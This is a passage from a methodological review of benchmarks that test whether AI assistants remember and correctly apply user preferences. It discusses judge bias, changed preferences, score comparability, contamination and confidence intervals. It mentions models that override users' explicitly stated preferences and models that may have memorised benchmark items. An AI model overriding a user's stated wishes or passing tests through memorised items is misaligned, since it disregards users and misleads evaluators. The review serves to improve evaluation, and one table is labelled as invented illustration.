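These percentages don't describe everyday use, because a language model first picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory changed the answer most. They also don't show how often an answer respected a stated preference, because the memories included jobs, recent events and inferred tastes, and participants chose the answer they liked better overall. The study still shows that a tester can't assume a more personal answer is better.

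Automatic judges chose answers with memory more often than people did. On the 291 pairs where a participant had expressed a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 as a judge 67.2%, and a ready-made reward model 81.1%. Training an assistant on these verdicts would teach it to over-apply stated preferences. The judges in PrefEval and BenchPreS are less exposed to this bias because they check for a particular preference instead of choosing between two answers.

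The paper's remedy is a small reward model trained on the participants' choices. A language model compares the two answers on features such as length, headings, the relevance of the memories and unwarranted assumptions about the user. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each feature. The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people who weren't in the training data, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 judging the answers directly.

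Always guessing "without memory" would have been right 55.0% of the time. But the paper also gives this baseline for each of the three answering models, and together these imply that a guess based only on which model wrote the pair would be right about 64% of the time. The reward model beats that by nine points. It gave the most weight to the number of headings and the length of the answer, so it has learned a good deal about users' taste in layout as well as their taste in memory. Its accuracy may also be near its limit, because even users' own verdicts, the best labels available for this question, are inconsistent. When ten participants judged some pairs again three days later, they picked the same side in only 74% of the cases where they had felt strongly, and 59% where they had felt a slight preference.

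### Preferences the user never stated

In a more speculative form of over-application, the model acts on a preference it has deduced from something quite different. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make such deductions. In one task, the model reads a user's chats about work and leisure, infers a personality trait, and uses psychological research on that trait to choose a way of helping the user cope with distress. The answer marked correct always follows the inferred trait, so the task doesn't test whether the model can refrain from acting on it.

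Models were poor at choosing the intended coping strategy. They chose it 21% of the time with no history, 18% with the whole history and 24% with a summary. Fine-tuning on examples gave 18%. When the researchers inserted a plain statement such as "I prefer to regulate my emotions via reappraisal", a fine-tuned model got every item right. Following a stated preference is so much easier than inferring one that a high score on the stated version is no evidence that a model can infer preferences.

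The labels rest on averages over many people. Jiang and colleagues describe them as weak starting assumptions for users who have said nothing relevant, and write that they shouldn't override direct preferences or feedback. A tester could check whether a model follows this rule by adding users whose stated preference contradicts the prediction. If the research suggests reappraisal for someone with the user's personality but the user has said they would rather be distracted, the gold label is distraction, and a model that still offered reappraisal would be stereotyping the user.

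### When a life event changes the preference

A gold label can also become outdated when a user's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job but never says that her taste in conversation has changed. Months later, she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. A model that answers with more questions has recalled her earlier preference correctly but missed the change.

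HorizonBench simulates 360 such users, each with six months of conversation averaging 163,000 tokens. Each of its 4,245 questions has five possible answers, all suited to the question but written for different preferences. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference. A model whose mistakes were spread evenly across the four wrong answers would choose the outdated one in 25% of its mistakes. All 25 models chose it more often than that, and all were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right.

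Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for blind guessing. The filter probably explains part of that, because it kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the conversation history. A model that picks its default choice will usually be wrong on these questions, as it would be on PrefEval.

Poor search doesn't seem to be the cause, because two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points, so they could use the new preference when it was explicit.

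Whether a model should have inferred a changed preference depends on the strength of the evidence. To make the simulation realistic, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. The participants rated six related preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events had no such effect, so the mention of a new job alone is a poor reason to disregard a stated preference. In HorizonBench, the conversation about the event does not include the new preference, and only some histories contain later hints of it. The correct answer is the new value the generator set, but a careful human reader might not be able to infer it.

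A tester can settle this by giving people the same histories and keeping the items on which they agree. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026), an article by a language model on an AI news site, summarises a paper that tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were reportedly almost perfect when the user stated a change, but when an event implied it they got 2.2% to 13.3% right, while people got 93.3%. These figures are second-hand and need checking against the paper, but they fit HorizonBench's pattern and suggest that people can recognise at least some implied changes.

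Barlark also reports that presenting the test as an ordinary conversation raised accuracy by 52 points, but that the models then began to override preferences users had stated explicitly. If so, the fix replaced one error with its opposite, much as a model can lower its misapplication rate by applying fewer preferences of every kind. A test of changing preferences needs events that change the preference and events that don't, such as a move to Chicago, which doesn't make a user like jazz.

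### Two statements that disagree

Users also contradict themselves outright. Zhao and colleagues found that models did better when a conversation contained several preferences, even when some of them conflicted. If the extra statements help by drawing attention to preferences, a user who plainly states a change of mind makes the model's task easier. This is consistent with the near-perfect results Barlark reports for stated changes.

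When a user's stated preference changes, the item is usually labelled according to the later statement, but the question may need to change as well. If a user says "I don't like jazz" and later "I've really come round to jazz", the default answer to a question about New Orleans, which recommends jazz clubs, suits the user, so a model that retains neither remark will pass. Reversing the order, so that a jazz lover goes off jazz, makes the default answer wrong, but that answer doesn't show whether the model retained only the old remark or neither.

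When a user's preference changes, a test with three possible answers can separate models that ignore the preference from models that follow an outdated one. Suppose the user first says "I only listen to zydeco" and later "I'm tired of zydeco, I only want blues now". A model that suggests the usual jazz clubs has used neither statement, one that suggests zydeco has used the old one, and one that suggests blues has used the new one. The outdated option in HorizonBench's multiple-choice test serves the same purpose.

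A user's most recent statement is a poor guide to their preference when it differs in scope from earlier ones. A user who says "I don't like jazz" in March and "we loved the jazz brunch" in June may have changed their mind, or may have enjoyed the brunch while still disliking jazz. The table shows how each kind of case affects the gold label for a question about a New Orleans trip.

| What the model knows | Gold label |
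|---|---|
| The user dislikes jazz and is planning their own trip | Avoid jazz |
| The user dislikes jazz and is planning a trip for a father who loves it | Include jazz |
| The user disliked jazz, then said they had come to like it | Jazz is welcome |
| The user disliked jazz, then mentioned joining a jazz band | Probably welcome, if human readers agree |
| The user dislikes jazz but enjoyed a jazz brunch | No single label |

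For the last row, a tester can leave the item out, as BenchPreS does with disputed cases, or score it both ways and report a range.

### Does a preference hold until the user withdraws it?

These labels reflect a disagreement about what a stated preference is. On one view, it is a standing instruction. The user chose to state it, can withdraw it at any time, and shouldn't have to wonder whether the assistant will still follow it. PrefEval's scoring follows this view, counting any recommendation that breaks the preference as an error unless the answer explains why. The view has obvious appeal for allergies, religious diets, and orders like "don't bring up Stan again".

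The other view treats a preference as evidence about what the user wants now. *BenchPreS* criticises models for treating preferences as rules that apply everywhere. Feng, Gan and colleagues cite an old principle of interface design, that a system should leave the user in control, and take it to mean that the present request outranks past preferences. The same principle could support the opposite view, because overruling a user's explicit preference also takes control away from them. The dispute is over how much an assistant may infer from a request. "Plan my father's birthday" is strong evidence that the father's tastes should decide, while a new job is weak evidence that the user has tired of Socratic questions.

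Part of the disagreement goes away once the costs are on the table. Let p be the probability that the preference applies to the request, M the cost of missing it when it does, and A the cost of applying it when it doesn't. Applying the preference is the better bet when pM > (1 − p)A, which means when

p > A/(A + M).

If missing a peanut allergy is ten times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the assistant should act on the allergy whenever p is above 9%, which in practice means until the user withdraws it. If wrongly including an emoji in a letter to an immigration officer is ten times as bad as wrongly leaving it out, the assistant should include it only when at least 91% sure that it belongs there. When both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and ordinary tastes in music or food probably fall near that. An assistant that follows every preference until it is withdrawn will therefore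 put the emoji in the letter, while one that is equally willing to set aside any preference based on context will eventually overlook the allergy.

Scoring depends on which view the tester takes. If preferences hold until withdrawn, a tester can write one label per preference, and HorizonBench's "outdated" option becomes the right answer wherever the user never stated the change. The models' main weakness on that benchmark would then count as respecting the user's preferences. If context decides, people have to label each combination of preference and request, and the test must report misapplications as well as applications. The two sides agree on the father's birthday only if people who hold the first view accept that "I don't like jazz" was never about other people's parties, which already requires interpreting the statement in context.

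An assistant unsure which rule applies can also say so. "I've left out the jazz clubs, but tell me if your father would enjoy one" respects the old remark and leaves the decision to the user. A model can't give this kind of answer in BenchPreS, where it may write only the finished letter, or in HorizonBench, where it must pick one of five options. To credit such an answer, a tester could have a simulated user reply, as iPrefBench does, and score the final itinerary together with the number of questions the model asked. The score should include the number of questions because a model could otherwise avoid every error by asking about everything.

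## Comparing published scores

In the original PrefEval paper, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 13% without a reminder and 99% with one, so even there "accuracy on PrefEval" could refer to either condition. Later studies changed the test much more. Several replaced free-text answers with a choice among four options, one trained its system on most of the benchmark before testing it, and one gave the model the preference directly.

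### One name for several measurements

| Study | Preference form | Answer format | What the model had | Judge | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Explicit | Free text | Conversation with 10 filler turns | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,000 | 13% (Claude 3 Sonnet) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Explicit | Free text | The same, plus a reminder | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,000 | 99% (Claude 3 Sonnet) |
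| Zhao and colleagues | Explicit | Multiple choice | The same, without the reminder | None | 1,000 | 42–74% (six models) |
| Fu and colleagues | Implicit | Scores for four given answers | The preference itself | None | 200 | 92–98% (four models) |
| Lee and colleagues | Explicit | Free text | Passages found by EPIC | Llama 3.3 70B | 570 | 62–78% (three models) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not stated | Multiple choice | Conversations found by Weaver | None | Not stated | 91.1% |
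| Qin and colleagues | Apparently mixed | Multiple choice | User turns chosen by a trained selector | None | 99 | 98% and 100% (two models) |
| Han and colleagues | Explicit | Multiple choice | Notes on a conversation with 50 filler turns | None | 1,000 | 89.2% |
| Han and colleagues | Implicit | Multiple choice | The same kind of notes | None | 1,000 | 69.4% |

Three of these studies also tested MemoryBank, an older system that stores and retrieves memories of past conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, it scored 89.9% in Qin and colleagues' study and 25.6% in Lee and colleagues'. The memory system and the answering model were the same, so most of the 64-point gap must come from how the two teams set up and scored the test. Zheng and colleagues got 83.5% for MemoryBank with a different answering model.

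The first two rows are directly comparable because only the reminder changed. The third row differs from the first only in format, which has a large effect. The same six models averaged 10–17% in free text. In the multiple-choice version, they could get 25% by guessing and only had to recognise a suitable answer, whereas a single bad suggestion can fail a free-text answer.

Zhao and colleagues recommend multiple choice as an efficient substitute for free text, because the two scores correlated at 0.73 across 360 combinations of model, prompting method and distance. Much of that correlation probably comes from distance and prompting, which move both scores in the same direction. It doesn't show that the two formats rank models or methods alike, and they clearly don't for self-critique, which improved free-text answers but left the Claude models and Mistral 8x7B with lower multiple-choice scores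 than they had with no help. When these models couldn't find the preference, they tended to switch to another option at random.

Han and colleagues' explicit row is the closest match to the multiple-choice row from the original paper, but their filler is five times as long and their answering model is different. Comparisons within their study are safer, such as the one between their memory system, HiPS, and the raw conversation. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 32.4% with the raw conversation. Some of their other comparisons are harder to interpret. MemSkill, the strongest rival, scored 82.6%, but it ran on an 80-billion-parameter model, so both the model and the memory method differed.

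The 32.4% score also shows why multiple choice needs its own no-preference control. If a model without the preference would get 25% right, the score implies that Qwen2.5-7B used the preference on about 10% of items. But it got only 8% right on questions about pets, well below chance. Either the wrong options there are more attractive, as expected when the usual answer breaks the preference, or some replies named no valid option. If the true baseline were 8% for every topic, the model would have used the preference on about 27% of items. In free text, by contrast, two Claude models passed the pet questions unusually often by luck, so a control run in one format can't replace a control run in the other.

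Weaver's 91.1% and HiPS's 89.2% can't be used to rank the two systems. Weaver used Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer and larger model than HiPS did, and Zheng and colleagues don't give the preference form, the distance or the number of PrefEval questions. Some of their scores, such as MemoryBank's 83.54%, are impossible for a single run over 1,000 or 3,000 questions, so they must have used some other number or averaged several runs. They also scored the same written answers by comparing their wording with the text of the right option, which gave Weaver 82.6% for exact matches and 85.4% for word overlap. Weaver's lead of 7.6 points over MemoryBank is more informative than any of these scores, because both systems used the same model and context limit.

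Fu and colleagues' scores of 92–98% are for their judge, PREF. PREF receives the preference directly, so these scores don't measure whether a model would remember or apply a preference unprompted.

EPIC's row resembles the first two in form and format, but its test covers 570 of the questions, uses a different judge, and searches strangers' chats instead of the user's own conversation. The score also depends on the similarity threshold, which Lee and colleagues set at 0.3 partly to save memory. Lowering it to 0.2 raises EPIC's score with Llama 3.1 8B from 65.6% to 77.5%.

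### Training on the benchmark

Qin and colleagues' scores need a further qualification because they trained their system on 801 other PrefEval items, and such training can help. In the original paper's Mistral 7B experiment, described earlier, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on 16 of the 20 topics. On the other four, it did better than the untrained model had with RAG, the best earlier method.

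Using new topics rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had memorised which hotels or cars to recommend. The model might still have learned the pattern of the items. In this benchmark, the user normally states the preference first, unrelated conversation follows, and the preference applies to the last question. A model could do well on all 20 topics by learning to apply whatever preference the first message contains.

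The other evidence fits both a general ability and a narrow habit. Training with ten filler turns carried over to conversations with 70, but a habit of relying on the first message would carry over too, since that message stays first however long the conversation gets. Training also increased the model's attention to the preference (the weight it puts on that part of its input as it writes) by up to 4.97%, but either a general ability or a narrow habit would produce that increase.

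A tester could separate them by moving the preference to the middle of the conversation and adding questions it shouldn't affect. A model that had learned only the habit would leave jazz out of the school essay on Louis Armstrong.

Qin and colleagues' results suggest that training on PrefEval helps almost regardless of how the training labels are produced. Scores rose by 18 questions out of 99 after training with labels from their probability score and by 22 with labels from embedding similarity, and the two trained versions finished two questions apart. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to training the selector and the answering model together. Han and colleagues trained HiPS on 423 questions from PersonaMem and none from PrefEval, so its score of 89.2% is better evidence of a skill that transfers, though PersonaMem is also multiple choice.

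Newer models may have been trained on PrefEval even if their developers didn't intend it. Since 2025, the Amazon Science repository has included the preferences, the questions and the notes on why each question is hard, along with code for training on them. A developer who collects text from the web could easily pick these up. The scores above don't show that this happened to any particular model, but a high score from a 2026 model is weaker evidence than the same score would have been in 2024.

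The no-preference control can also help detect memorisation. A model that has memorised the item about a luxury car will suggest electric cars even after the tester has removed the preference. Default answers also change for other reasons, so the tester should write new questions on the same topics and see whether the public ones are easier. The repository includes the script that produced the first drafts. The tester can also reverse the preference. If the user now refuses to drive an electric car, a model that repeats the memorised answer will fail an item that should be easy.

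### How much of a difference is chance

A score based on n questions has a margin of error, at the usual 95% level, of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of answers that pass. PrefEval has 1,000 pairs on 20 topics, or about 50 per topic. For a score of 50% on one topic, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/50), which is 14 points either way.

| Items | Where this number occurs | Margin near 50% | Margin near 90% |
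|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One PrefEval topic | ±14 | ±8 |
| 99 | Qin and colleagues | ±10 | ±6 |
| 200 | Fu and colleagues | ±7 | ±4 |
| 570 | Lee and colleagues | ±4 | ±2 |
| 1,000 | All of PrefEval's pairs | ±3 | ±2 |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For a system that gets 99 of 99 questions right, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval works better in such cases and gives a range of 96% to 100%. Qin and colleagues' trained system got 97 of 99, which gives a range of 93% to 99%, so it can't be distinguished from the untrained model that read everything the user had said and got 98.

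The public leaderboard in the Amazon Science repository covers ten models on about 56 questions about one topic, restaurants. After ten turns without a reminder, o1-preview scored 50% and the other nine scored between 0% and 11%, with an average of 5.9%. If all nine had a true accuracy of 5.9%, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, which matches the actual standard deviation. The leaderboard is therefore not good evidence that any of the nine follows preferences better than another without a reminder.

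The leaderboard ranks models by their score with a reminder. Some of the gaps are real, such as the one between GPT-4o (98%) and Llama 3 70B (37%). The order at the top is less certain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, in fourth place with 91%, failed only four more questions than GPT-4o. Even if the two models' results differed on only those four questions, there would be a one in eight chance of all four favoring the same model if the models were equally good.

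That calculation uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. When two systems do so, only the questions on which they disagree matter. If one system alone passes b questions and the other alone passes c, the margin for the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

On implicit preferences, HiPS scored 69.4% and MemSkill scored 68.4%, a difference of ten questions out of 1,000. If the two systems disagreed on 100 questions, the margin of error would be about two points and the lead could easily be due to chance. If they disagreed on only 20, the margin of error would be 0.9 points and the lead would probably be real. The published totals fit both cases, so a study that reports small leads should also release its results for each question.

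Most of these scores appear to come from a single run, and a second run can give a different score. Lee and colleagues report 65.6% for EPIC in their main results but 64.0% in a side comparison that used the same benchmark and answering model. They don't explain the difference, which amounts to nine of the 570 questions.

Repeating a run averages out changes in a model's answers but doesn't add any questions. In the retrieval tests described earlier, Zheng and colleagues ran each group of 40 PersonaMem questions three times. For a score of 72.5%, the margin of error would be 14 points with 40 questions and eight with 120 independent ones. The margin for 40 questions run three times is somewhere in between.

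### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge can change a score even if every answer stays the same. Suppose 60% of a system's answers should pass. A judge that misjudges 5% of both good and bad answers will produce a score of 59%. A more lenient judge that rejects 2% of good answers and passes 15% of bad ones will produce a score of about 65%. A reader comparing the two scores would mistake the difference of about six points for an improvement in the system.

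Lee and colleagues say they use PrefEval's scoring protocol "without modification", but they replaced Claude 3 Sonnet with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Using another judge is reasonable, and Zhao and colleagues suggest a local model for testers who can't use Claude 3 Sonnet. The new judge still needs its own check, because the 5% error rate that Lee and colleagues' appendix repeats from the original paper applies only to Claude 3 Sonnet. Their comparisons between search methods are safer than comparisons with the original paper, because the same judge graded every method.

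Running both judges on the same answers shows how much the new judge changes the score. These invented results cover 300 answers drawn from every system in the comparison.

| | New judge passes | New judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 150 | 6 |
| Old judge fails | 18 | 126 |

The old judge passes 52% of the answers and the new one 56%. The formula for paired results gives a margin of about three points on this difference, so the new judge is probably more lenient. The two judges agree on 92% of the answers, but that level of agreement can still allow a shift in scores larger than many published leads.

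People should then read the 24 answers on which the judges disagree to find out which judge is right more often. They should also read some of the answers on which the judges agree, since two language models can make the same mistake. When the old judge is no longer available, the tester can regrade old answers only if the earlier study published them with their verdicts.

### What to report

Readers can compare a new score with others if the report states:

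- the result of the no-preference control, for the same model and answer format
- the full prompt, including any reminder or instruction to use memories, and any training on PrefEval or similar items
- the distance between the preference and the question in turns and tokens, or what the model received from memory instead of the conversation
- the form of the preference and the format of the answer
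- the judge, its prompt, and how often it wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers in a sample that people checked
- the number of different questions, the number of runs, and an interval for the score and for any claimed lead
- the misapplication rate on questions where the model should have held the preference back
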